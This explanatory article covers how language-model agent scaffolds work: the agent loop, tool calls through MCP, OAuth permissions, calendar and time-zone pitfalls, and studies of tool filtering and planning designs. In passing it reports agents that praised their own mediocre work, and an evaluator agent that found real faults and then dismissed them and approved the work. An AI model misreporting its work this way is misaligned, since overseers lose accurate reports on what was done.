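# Language Models as Planning Agents: Scaffolds, Calendars and Long Tasks, and What They Show about Capability

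## What is an agent scaffold, and what does it add to a language model?

An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. A language model and its scaffold form an agent, a system that works towards a goal over several steps. An agent might look for a free hour in two calendars, send the invitation, and check the next morning whether both people accepted. A model can't do any of this without a scaffold because it only produces text.

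Agents of this kind began as hobby projects in 2023. By the end of 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft each had one for errands and office work. These agents have revived the AI researcher Leo Gao's 2020 suggestion that a language model inside the right software could be an early form of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system able to do most of the mental work that people do).

### A single call to a language model

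A language model is a neural network that its developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text goes on. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, so that a thousand tokens come to about 750 words. For any text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

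The program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Developers then train the model further, so that the probable continuation of a question is a useful answer to it. Seen from outside, one call to the model is text in and text out. (Most current models accept images as well, but this changes nothing in what follows.)

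A call to a language model does not change the numbers that make up its network, so the model keeps no record of the call. A chat application makes the conversation seem continuous by sending all of it again with every new message. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits how much the application can send. It is measured in tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Windows of several hundred thousand tokens are now common.

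A call to a bare language model has no effect on the world beyond the text it returns. If someone asks the model to cancel Thursday's dentist appointment, it may well output a polite confirmation, since such exchanges usually continue that way, but the appointment will still be booked. The model also has no clock. Its training text stops at some date before its release, and it has today's date only if somebody puts it in the input. No computation takes place between calls, so the model cannot wait until Thursday and then do something.

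### What the scaffold adds

The scaffold fills these gaps with fairly ordinary software. It lets the model act through tools, which are named functions, such as one that lists calendar events and another that sends an email. The scaffold describes the tools in the model's input text, and the model can then output a tool call, a structured request to run one of them. The scaffold runs the function, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting applications to agents. The loop then sends the result back to the model in a new call, so the next output can depend on it.

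The scaffold provides memory by storing notes, files or old conversations outside the model and copying the relevant parts back into the context window when a task needs them. It also places instructions at the start of every call. These typically cover the agent's purpose, the user's name and time zone, the current date, and which actions need the user's permission.

A language model has no clock, but a scaffold can run it on a schedule. When a timer goes off or an event occurs, such as the arrival of new mail, the scaffold starts the loop with a standing instruction in place of the user's request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a September feature that lets a change in a connected app start an automation, for example one that prepares a summary whenever new information appears in a channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. In such agents, which companies like to call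 "always-on", the scaffold stays on and the model computes only when the scaffold calls it.

Software companies now sell the scaffold as a product. OpenAI (2026) sells developers access to a managed version of the harness behind Codex, its coding agent, through its Agents API. The service maintains continuity across many calls, recovers from failures, and handles compaction, which replaces the earlier record with a shorter summary when the context window fills up. The developer supplies the tools and the purpose.

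An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, borrows from psychology to describe the model as a "cognitive engine" that performs much of the thinking. In this account, the other components make the whole system goal-directed and fill gaps in the model's abilities. The comparison is helpful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the scaffold does any thinking, since most of the scaffold is bookkeeping.

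### The agent loop

The centre of a scaffold is the agent loop, the cycle in which the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. In outline it is very short:

```
record = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(record)
    if reply contains no tool call: show reply to user and stop
    result = run the tool call
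    record = record + reply + result
```

Suppose that on Monday, 7 December 2026, a user types "what is on my calendar tomorrow?" The scaffold sends the model a record containing the scaffold's standing instructions, which include today's date and the user's time zone; a description of a tool that lists calendar events between two times; and the user's question. The model replies with a tool call for the events between 00:00 on 8 December and 00:00 on 9 December.

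Because the reply contains a tool call, the loop continues. The scaffold passes the request to the calendar service, using the access the user granted when connecting the account, and gets back two entries, for a dentist's appointment at 9:30 and a budget meeting at 14:00. It adds the tool call and the entries to the record, which already contains the user's question, and calls the model again. The record is the only connection between the two calls. This time the probable continuation is a sentence telling the user about the two appointments. Because it contains no tool call, the scaffold shows it to the user and stops.

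The scaffold made two calls to the model and one to the calendar, which the model never accessed directly. The result depends heavily on small details in the record. If the scaffold had left out the line with the date, the model might still have produced a tool call, but for the wrong Tuesday, and the user would have received a fluent but incorrect answer.

A longer job repeats the same six lines more times. To move a dentist appointment to a free morning next week and tell a colleague, an agent might read two calendars, look up the dentist's opening hours, change an event and send a message. The model's output determines each step and when the work is finished, so nobody writes out the sequence beforehand. This distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program that uses a language model at a fixed point.

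This freedom requires more reading, because the last line of the loop lengthens the record and the model rereads all of it each round. If the record starts at *s* tokens and each round adds *k*, the model reads *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. With a starting record of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per round, the two-round calendar question takes 5,000 tokens of reading, and a 100-round task takes more than five million. Providers lower the bill by storing the work already done on the unchanged part of the record, but the whole record still has to fit in the context window.

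### From AutoGPT to trained agents

Two projects made the loop famous. Around the end of March 2023, within days of each other, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, described the program he soon released as BabyAGI. AutoGPT is still the best-known example of a language model agent, according to LessWrong.

The user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT then called GPT-4 repeatedly, instructing it to reply in a fixed format with a plan, a criticism of it and one command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. By default the user approved each command, but a "continuous" setting removed this check. BabyAGI was a smaller script, little more than a hundred lines long, built around a task list. One call to the model carried out the first task, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and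 a third put the list in order. In the original version the model had no tools for acting outside the script, so it "carried out" a task by writing text about it.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI drew attention partly because they appeared two weeks after GPT-4, and anyone with an OpenAI account and some patience could run them. People watched a program break the goal of starting a business into steps and begin on them without further help. BabyAGI's name, which alludes to artificial general intelligence, added to the interest. Within weeks, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects that interest them.

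Few people got finished work out of them. The agents repeated searches, got sidetracked into subtasks of subtasks, and stopped when the model's reply didn't follow the required format. BabyAGI had no proper way to finish, since each completed task generated new ones. The context window was part of the problem. A record growing as in the example above would have exceeded GPT-4's limit of 8,192 tokens by the eighth call. Both projects therefore kept older material in a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current text. This works well for finding passages on a similar subject but poorly for establishing what the agent did an hour ago. LessWrong calls such memory "quite limited" and compares its effect to that of memory problems in people, which limit the complexity and length of the tasks they can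 manage. Cost was also a problem, since fifty calls with a nearly full window cost about twelve dollars at OpenAI's price of three cents per thousand input tokens, even if they produced nothing useful.

The underlying problem was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to continue text and answer people in conversation, not to work through dozens of tool calls, notice when one failed and try something else. Over the next two years, developers set about training models to do this. In June 2023, OpenAI released versions of its models trained to write tool calls in a reliable format. Later, developers used reinforcement learning on whole tasks, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the kinds of output that led to success more probable. The loop changed far less than the models used in it.

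By July 2025, language models with scaffolds were a mainstream product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a version of ChatGPT with its own computer. In one example, the user asked it to look at their calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings based on recent news. All the examples began with a request from the user. OpenAI has since marked the post as outdated.

### Personal agents at the end of 2026

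The newer products differ from ChatGPT agent mainly in that they keep working between requests. Enthusiasts first got this from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. It became popular with early adopters at the start of 2026, before its founder went to OpenAI, according to McCall's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*. Users install it on their own machine, which takes some skill, connect the accounts they want it to reach, and message it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A timer wakes it at intervals, so it can act without a message from its owner. In September, OpenClaw was popular among developers, but agents in general had "yet to catch on widely", according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

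On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an agent built on OpenClaw that it says acts "without needing to be prompted each time". Scout connects to Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, which gives it access to a worker's chats, email, calendar and contacts. A desktop app also gives it access to the browser, local files and MCP servers. Scout can arrange meetings across time zones, and it blocks out calendar time for work when it finds an upcoming deadline. Microsoft says the agent has taken on coordination in early use by its own employees, but gives no figures. At launch, Scout was an experimental release, open to a private preview group and to organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

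In June Microsoft used the name Autopilot for this whole category of agents. In November it gave the same name to a new feature of its Copilot assistant, which Spataro (2026) introduced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Most customers could not simply switch the feature on. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists Autopilot among the features that need Frontier membership, an extra licence, or both.

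Meta aimed its agent, Muse, at the general public from the start. Muse works through a browser and any apps the user connects, and people can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) mentions email, travel booking and shopping, and promises help coordinating the user's time, though it does not name calendars among the connections. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, makes suggestions unprompted, and asks for approval before sending an email or buying something. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's data centres, with a browser, a file system and a terminal for typed commands. Meta began releasing Muse in the United States in September, free for ordinary use, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

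OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots". A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, and works in the apps that its user connects. The user gives it a goal and sets what it may do alone, and it keeps working between conversations. At the launch, OpenAI showed dots scheduling meetings, among other uses, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Since late October, some American subscribers have had a beta feature that lets a dot text them unprompted.

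At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a great deal of computing power, as one would expect of an agent whose loop keeps running while its owner sleeps. On 2 December, after efficiency gains, the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots have been available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, and on by default for Enterprise customers.

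Google uses the name Gemini for two agents, one for the workplace and one for everyone else. It unveiled the workplace agent on 8 October. That agent can write and run code and connects to Gmail, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slack and Microsoft 365, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*. It is less clear how much work this agent starts without being asked.

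The consumer version is a Task mode in the Gemini app, which began earlier in the year as Gemini Spark. Woodward announced on 17 November that it had become free in six countries (*Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). The user moves a switch from Chat to Task and types the job. Gemini can then use the email, calendar, files, photos, passwords and payment cards that the user already keeps with Google (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). Tasks run in the background, and the user can schedule them to recur (MobileSyrup, *Tasks in Gemini is now in Canada, can do your busywork*, 2026). In early December Google opened the mode to 184 more markets, with Europe still to come (Simons, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, 2026).

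Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the app, illustrated Task mode with an errand of his own. He asked Gemini to book an early Friday service for the family car at one of the two nearest dealerships. It found them on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, agreed on a time and entered it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. In terms of the loop, this is a handful of tool calls, each depending on the result of the one before. But this is a single success that the seller chose, so it doesn't show how often the same request results in no appointment or a double booking.

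## How does a model read and change a calendar, an inbox and a task list?

A language model reads and changes a calendar through tool calls, which the scaffold carries out. Different calendars accept different requests, so the scaffold must first describe the available tools to the model.

### The parts of a tool call

A tool description consists of a name, an explanation in ordinary language, and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool takes and the form of each one. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists 23 arguments for the tool that adds calendar events, of which only the title, the start and the end are compulsory. A shortened version looks like this:

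```
name:         create_event
description:  Creates an event on the given calendar.
arguments:    summary    text, required   (the title)
              startTime  text, required   e.g. 2026-04-30T10:00:00
              endTime    text, required
              attendees  list, optional
              timeZone   text, optional   e.g. America/Los_Angeles
```

The explanations also serve as instructions to the model. For example, Google uses the explanation of the argument for all-day events to warn models against limiting a whole day to working hours, presumably because they had been doing so.

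Suppose a user asks for half an hour with a colleague, Ana, on Friday at ten. The model might reply:

```
{"name": "create_event",
 "arguments": {"summary": "Catch-up with Ana",
               "startTime": "2026-12-11T10:00:00",
               "endTime": "2026-12-11T10:30:00",
               "attendees": [{"email": "ana@example.com"}]}}
```

This is JSON, a common notation for labelled data. The calendar has not changed yet. The scaffold checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and it may ask the user for approval. It then passes the call to the calendar service, which creates the event and returns a description of it, including an ID. The scaffold adds this reply to the record.

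If the call fails, the error message goes into the record instead. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends this for errors that a model can often correct on a second attempt, such as a date in the wrong format. These checks only cover the form of a call, so one that books Thursday instead of Friday passes them all.

Changing an event usually takes at least two tool calls. Google's update tool requires the event's ID, which people rarely include in a request, so the model first has to get it from a tool that lists or searches events. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) includes 60 test tasks for Google Calendar, and in 50 of them the agent had to look up the identifiers itself.

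Inboxes and task lists work the same way. A mail tool returns messages with their IDs, senders, subjects and text, and a reply tool takes a message's ID and the text of the reply. For a task list, one tool typically returns the open tasks, and others add a task or mark one as done. Task lists can also be linked to calendars. For example, when a user sets aside focus time for a task in Google's task list, the calendar entry includes the task's ID.

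### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, each scaffold's developer would have to write a separate connection to each application. Under MCP, the company behind an application writes one MCP server, a program that offers the application's functions as tools. The scaffold contains one MCP client for each server it uses.

The client mainly uses two requests. It sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and schemas of the tools, which the scaffold then copies into the model's input. It sends `tools/call` with the name of one tool and the arguments that the model wrote. According to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, its calendar server offers nine tools. They list calendars; list, search and fetch events; suggest free times; create, update and delete events; and answer invitations.

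The protocol changed considerably in July 2026. Client and server used to begin with an exchange of greetings and then keep a session open. Now each request carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can handle it. If a tool needs something from the user halfway through, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, the server returns a reply marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), counts close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. (Automated systems download the same package over and over, so this is a poor guide to the number of users.)

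### Logins and permissions

An agent that works in somebody's calendar needs access to the account but should not need the password. Most services solve this with OAuth, a standard for delegated access. The scaffold sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, where the user logs in and sees which permissions the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, the service gives the scaffold an access token, a long string of characters unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. The scaffold attaches this access token to every request and never has to include it in the model's input.

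Each token covers certain scopes, or named permissions. Google's setup guide lists four for the calendar server: seeing which calendars a user has, seeing free and busy times, reading events, and reading and changing events. The tool that suggests meeting times needs only the free/busy scope, so an agent can find a gap in a colleague's day without learning what their meetings are about. But scopes are fairly coarse. The scope for changing events covers both creating and deleting them, so a user who wants to allow only creation has to rely on approval prompts or scaffold settings.

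When an application has no MCP server or other programming interface that an agent can use, the agent can operate it through the screen, as ChatGPT agent did with its own computer. The scaffold gives the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and the scaffold performs it and takes another screenshot. This works for nearly anything that a person can use, but it is slow, because a booking that takes one `create_event` call can turn into a dozen clicks and keystrokes, with a call to the model for each. A calendar's month view may also hide the fourth meeting of a busy day behind a small link, so the agent can miss it. Because the browser is logged in as the user, the agent can do whatever the user could do there, with no scopes to limit it.

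### An interview for Thursday

In *Four parties, one interview slot*, Weekday, a company that builds test environments for agents, published a complete run of a scheduling task involving fictional people. On 16 August 2026, Weekday gave Claude Opus 5 a simulated workspace with 41 tools, 84 files, three emails and a calendar. A second model played the user and made a vague request, asking the agent to set up a final-round interview using details in the inbox and to make sure the right people knew.

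The emails contained the real task. Deepa Rao, the hiring manager, wanted 45 minutes with a candidate, Karthik Menon, on Thursday 2 July. She had to finish by 13:00 for a board call, and a design review that morning could not move. Rehan Qureshi, from the agency representing Karthik, wrote that Karthik was busy until 13:00 Berlin time, or 11:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), and that nobody should email him directly or put him on the invitation. Farida Khan, who runs scheduling at the company, asked to be on the invitation and wrote that the agency must be told only the time, the format and the names of the panel.

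The agent made nine tool calls in six rounds. All times are in UTC.

| Round | Call | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the messages in the inbox | The three emails |
| 1 | Check which account is signed in | The user's address |
| 2 | Fetch calendar events for 2 July | Standup 9:15–9:30; design review 11:00–11:45, not movable; board call 13:00–14:00 |
| 2 | Search the mail for "Karthik" | The same three emails |
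| 3 | Check availability, 12:00–12:45 | Free |
| 4 | Create event, 12:00–12:45, with Deepa, Farida and the user | Created, with an ID; nobody has responded yet |
| 5 | Reply to Deepa with the time and the reasons for it | Sent |
| 5 | Reply to Rehan with the time in UTC and Berlin time, the format and the panel | Sent |
| 6 | Reply to Farida with the time and a note of what the agency knows | Sent |

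The constraints left a gap from 11:45 to 13:00, so the interview could start at any time between 11:45 and 12:15. The agent chose 12:00, which left 15 minutes free on either side. It then reported back to the user and pointed out that Rehan had not yet confirmed the time with Karthik. The run took 152 seconds and used about 141,000 tokens, most of them text that the model had already read in earlier rounds.

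Weekday graded the run with a program that checked the final calendar and the sent mail against 12 criteria. The run passed all of them, but they did not cover everything. The agent told the agency that the interview panel consisted of Deepa and the user, which may be right but was a guess, since nothing in the three emails establishes who was on the panel. The agent also named no attendees when it checked availability, so it never found out whether Farida was free. Weekday notes that other runs of the same model failed this task.

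### Why calendar data is hard

The interview had a fixed date and needed only one conversion between time zones. Ordinary requests are often harder, because even the date can be ambiguous. On Monday 7 December, "next Friday" means 11 December to some people and 18 December to others, and having today's date in the record doesn't settle which. When a phrase like this comes from an email, the agent has to count from the day the sender wrote it, so "tomorrow" in a message from Thursday means Friday, even if the agent reads it on Monday. One task by Pysklo and colleagues concerns a meteor shower "this Saturday at midnight", which could be the start or the end of Saturday. A person would probably work out from the rest of the message that the watch party follows an evening of setting up telescopes.

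A model can also get the dates of an all-day event wrong. Google's tool requires the end date to be the day after the event's last day, so a day off on 11 December has a start date of the 11th and an end date of the 12th. If the model gives the 11th for both, the event has no length.

Recurring events are difficult because a calendar stores a weekly meeting once, with a rule for repeating it. By default, Google's standard calendar API returns the series as one entry and lists individual meetings only if somebody has changed them, according to Google's *Recurring events*. The entry has the start time of the first meeting, so an agent checking a Friday in December might get an entry dated June and conclude that the Friday is free. The scaffold can avoid this with a setting that makes Google return every meeting separately. To move one meeting, the agent must use that meeting's own ID, because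 changing the series would move every week's meeting for everybody.

An event's status is separate from its attendees' replies. Google sets the status to "confirmed" by default, whether attendees have accepted, declined, tentatively accepted or not answered. In the interview example, the calendar returned a "confirmed" event while all three attendees still had to respond, and a careless summary would have led the user to believe that everyone was coming. If Google's tool for suggesting meeting times cannot read someone's calendar, it leaves that person out of the calculation and puts their address in a separate list. The model must check that list too, because the suggested times still look normal.

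A call can also succeed without the model receiving confirmation. Suppose the scaffold sends a `create_event` call, the calendar creates the event, and the connection breaks before the reply arrives, so the record contains a timeout. Repeating the call creates a second event and, by default, sends a second email to every guest. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and Google marks `create_event` as not idempotent. Google's *Create events* explains that ordinary programs can avoid duplicates by choosing the new event's ID themselves. If the first attempt worked, a second attempt with the same ID fails with a message that the identifier already exists, as Google's *Handle API errors* explains. The MCP version of the tool has no argument for an ID, so an agent that uses it should search the calendar for the event before trying again.

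Time zones cause errors because the time difference between two cities can change during the year. London is usually eight hours ahead of Los Angeles. In 2026 American clocks went forward on 8 March, according to *Daylight Saving Time Rules* from NIST, the American standards institute. British clocks went forward on 29 March, according to GOV.UK's *The clocks go back 27 October*. For the three weeks in between, the difference was seven hours. A weekly call at 9:00 on Wednesdays in Los Angeles, normally 17:00 in London, therefore took place at 16:00 London time on 11, 18 and 25 March. It was also at 16:00 on 28 October, because British clocks went back a week before American ones. A model that always adds eight hours would be right for most of the year, so testing could easily miss the mistake.

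Time zone rules also change. British Columbia and several other parts of Canada did not put their clocks back in November 2026, according to The Old Farmer's Almanac. Vancouver, which used to keep the same time as Los Angeles all year, is now an hour ahead of it in winter. Much of a model's training text was written before this change.

The best protection against conversion errors is to let the calendar server convert times. Google's descriptions instruct the model to pass the local time as the user gave it. If the user named a time zone, the model adds the zone's name from a standard database, such as "America/Los_Angeles". The server then converts the time using up-to-date rules. In Weekday's run, by contrast, the model wrote times in UTC and had to convert the interview time back to Berlin time for the agency, which it did correctly.

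### Scheduled runs

In all these examples, the agent loop starts when someone types a request. The model does nothing between calls, so in a scheduled run a timer or an event starts the loop instead. For a summary at seven each morning, the scaffold only has to store the time and a standing instruction.

Responding to events, such as a new email or a moved meeting, takes more work. The scaffold either receives notifications from the mail or calendar service or checks for changes at intervals. Checking every 15 minutes means 96 checks a day, most of which find nothing, so it makes sense to have an ordinary program do the checking and call the model only when there is something new. The scaffold also needs a list of the messages it has already dealt with, because otherwise two runs that start close together may both answer the same email.

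The new run starts with only what the scaffold puts in its record. The scaffold has to include the current date, the event that started the run, and any notes from earlier runs that the agent will need. If the instruction is "remind people who haven't replied", the agent has to look up who they are, even if it sent the invitations the day before.

An access token for Google's calendar server lasts about an hour. To run at seven in the morning while the user is away, the scaffold needs what Google calls offline access, which the user must grant beforehand and which lets the scaffold obtain new tokens without another login. When a company's software acts for employees without anyone signing in, Google lets it carry out only actions that need no interactive approval. Such an agent could read the day's meetings and draft a summary overnight, but a sensitive change to a shared event might have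 to wait until someone can approve it.

### Why more tools can lower accuracy

Connecting another application to an agent is easy, but each one adds tools. The tools' descriptions take up space in the context window, and the model rereads them in every round. More tools also give the model more ways to make mistakes. For example, an agent with two mail services may have two tools called `search`. The MCP specification suggests avoiding this clash by putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. Google's *MCP Reference* advises developers that offering an agent fewer tools can improve its performance.

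Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested this in June with 102 short tasks, split equally among calendars, email and files. They wrote 100 tools, including near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, risky ones such as `delete_file`, and irrelevant ones from fields such as finance. The tools returned fixed answers prepared in advance and did not connect to real applications. The agent could take at most six steps. Four models attempted every task under six methods of choosing which tools to show, for a total of 2,448 runs.

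The first method showed the agent all 100 tools at every step. Two others showed the five or ten tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the task. A fourth, "state-aware" filtering, showed every tool whose required inputs were already available. The remaining two used a program that searched for the shortest chain of tools from the information at hand to the goal. The program relied on the researchers' list of what information each tool needs and produces. For example, moving tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM requires `update_event`, which needs an event ID that `search_events` produces. The "full path" method showed every tool in the chain, while the researchers' own method, causal minimal tool filtering, showed only the next one.

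| Method | Tools shown per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| State-aware | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Full path | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Next tool only | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

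The two methods that planned a route did much better than the full list of 100 tools and used about a tenth of the tokens. The other filters did worse than no filter. Keyword matching can remove the tool that the agent needs, but state-aware filtering should always keep it, since the right next tool always has its inputs available. Yet with state-aware filtering, the models chose from about six tools instead of 100 and still failed more often. So the number of tools can't be the whole explanation. Which wrong tools remain also matters, and state-aware filtering leaves only those that the agent could run.

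The 99% also needs careful interpretation. When the model is given only one tool, the filter has already selected it, and the model only fills in the arguments. The filter could do this because the researchers had written down each task's goal and each tool's inputs and outputs. A real request like "sort out the interview" doesn't come with these descriptions. The experiment better supports the claim that a scaffold can take over part of the planning in well-defined tasks than the claim that short tool lists make models more accurate.

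The benefit also depended on the model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools available, so a filter could not improve their success rate. The next-tool method raised the success rate of Nova 2 Pro Preview from 83% to 100%, and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the four, from 48% to 94%. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026, which probably lose little accuracy with 100 tools. The savings in cost are more likely to last. Even for Claude Sonnet 4, the filter cut the tokens read and written per task from 24,858 to 1,819.

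For collections of hundreds or thousands of tools, Pysklo and colleagues instead favour having the model write a short program that uses the application's programming interface directly. The scaffold runs the program and returns its output. A single program can go through fifty calendar entries and change six of them without a call to the model for each, but it can also change the wrong entries before the model is called again.

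## How does a scaffold keep a plan going for hours or weeks?

The calendar tasks described so far take a few tool calls and finish within minutes, but organising a workshop takes hundreds of calls over several weeks. The agent has to choose steps that together achieve the goal and keep using information that no longer fits in its context window. Developers have several designs for choosing the steps and separate techniques for storing the information.

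### One step at a time or a whole plan

The simplest design is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. It is the agent loop with a short piece of written reasoning added before each tool call. The agent's only plan is whatever the model has written in the record.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes all the tool calls before the scaffold runs any of them. To move the dentist appointment to a free morning next week and tell Ana, the plan might be:

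```
$0 = search_events("dentist")
$1 = find_free_morning(next week)
$2 = update_event(event = $0, new time = $1)
$3 = send_email(to = Ana, new time = $1)
```

Each dollar sign with a number stands for the output of an earlier step. The scaffold fills in these values as it goes, so it can run all four steps without calling the model again. If a step fails, the scaffold can send the model the results so far and ask for a new plan for the rest.

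Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, describe the difference by what the model has in front of it when it chooses. In simplified form:

```
single step:      next action = model(request, actions and results so far)
whole plan:       all actions = model(request)
after a failure:  new plan    = model(request, actions and results so far)
```

A model that replans after a failure therefore reads the same information as one that works step by step, but less often. The researchers tested whether reading it less often reduces accuracy. They gave four models 3,044 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia, and ran every question three times under each design. Both designs used the same tools and nearly the same instructions. Models that wrote a whole plan could replan when a tool call failed or returned nothing.

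Planning the whole task at once and planning one step at a time were about equally accurate. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, whole-task planning did better in 11 and step-by-step planning in 9, and the gap was below four percentage points in 17 of the 20. Step-by-step planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens, largely because the scaffold resends the tool descriptions with every step. Questions that needed longer chains of dependent calls were harder under both designs, and step-by-step planning gave no consistent advantage on them.

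Two of the four models account for the large gaps. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.5% of the questions in one database set correctly with a whole plan and 69.1% with single steps. When a search returned nothing, it often repeated the same search. It repeated a call in 29% of those questions when working step by step, and in 2% when working from a plan. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out all the remaining steps makes a model more likely to change its approach. However, Qwen3-235B did better with single steps on the Wikipedia questions, answering 61.5% correctly, compared with 51.7% with a whole plan.

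All of these tasks were lookups, in which nothing changes while the agent works and a failed call is easy to recognise. Some office work is similar, such as adding the same video link to fifty calendar entries, and planning every step at the start works well for it. Work that depends on other people's answers is different, because a reply can make the rest of the plan useless without any tool call failing. If a speaker replies that she can't come, for example, a scaffold that replans only after errors would continue with the old plan and still order lunch for her. The researchers themselves expect step-by-step planning to remain preferable in exploratory or very uncertain settings.

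A plan also helps the scaffold find calls that can run at the same time, such as `$0` and `$1` above. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 tasks that combined smaller jobs such as web searches, map directions and calendar checks. GLM-4.5 mostly made its calls one after another and completed 65% of the work, but took a long time. GPT-4o ran more calls in parallel and completed 45%. Because these are different models, both now old, the comparison can't show whether running calls in parallel caused the lower completion rate.

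Many scaffolds combine the two designs, with a rough plan for the whole job and single steps within each part. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described such a scaffold for building software in March 2026. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. Anthropic instructed it to leave out technical details, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built afterwards. Likewise, if two speakers drop out of a workshop, the line "Confirm all speakers by the end of week 3" is still useful, but a list of forty prepared emails no longer is.

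### Separate roles and subagents

A scaffold can also divide the work among several calls to the same model, each with different instructions. In a planner-actor-rater design, the planner describes the next step, the actor turns it into a tool call, and the rater judges the call before the scaffold runs it.

Triframe belongs to this family. It is one of two scaffolds, along with ReAct, that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses for most of its measurements of how long a task agents can complete. METR (2026) describes a cycle that looks roughly like this:

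```
repeat:
    advice     = advisor(record)
    candidates = several actors, each given record + advice
    ratings    = several raters, each given record + candidates
    best       = the candidate with the highest rating
    result     = run best
    record     = record + best + result
```

With one advisor, three actors and two raters, for example, every action would take six calls to the model. But a bad proposal from one actor does no harm if another actor proposes a better one and the raters score it higher. This matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Raters don't help when all the candidates share a mistake, for example because the record contains the wrong date.

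*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater designs on a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found that the choice of design changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Widely used products still stay close to the simple ReAct loop. According to METR, OpenAI's Codex works much like ReAct, as does the main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although that agent can also start subagents when it needs them.

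The main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate model run with its own context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) presents the main benefit as saving space in the main agent's context, since a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If an agent hands over the comparison of twelve possible venues, it adds one summary to its context instead of twelve brochures. But the subagent starts with only what the main agent sends it. If the message omits that one participant uses a wheelchair, the subagent may recommend a venue with stairs, and its summary may not mention the stairs.

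A separate run can also check finished work. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. Giving the assessment to a second agent did not fix this by itself. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. But it was much easier to make a separate evaluator stricter by changing its instructions than to make the builder critical of its own work. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean, with 27 criteria for one stage of a program for making video games. When a single agent built the program, the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, which Anthropic chose to publish. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026),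 also from Anthropic, presents the same division between a "build" and a "judge" context.

### Keeping information outside the context window

A to-do list is the simplest way to keep a plan going. The agent writes the steps into a file or a special tool, checks off each one when it is done, and rereads the list before choosing what to do next. Even if everything else disappears from the record, the list still contains the goal and the progress so far.

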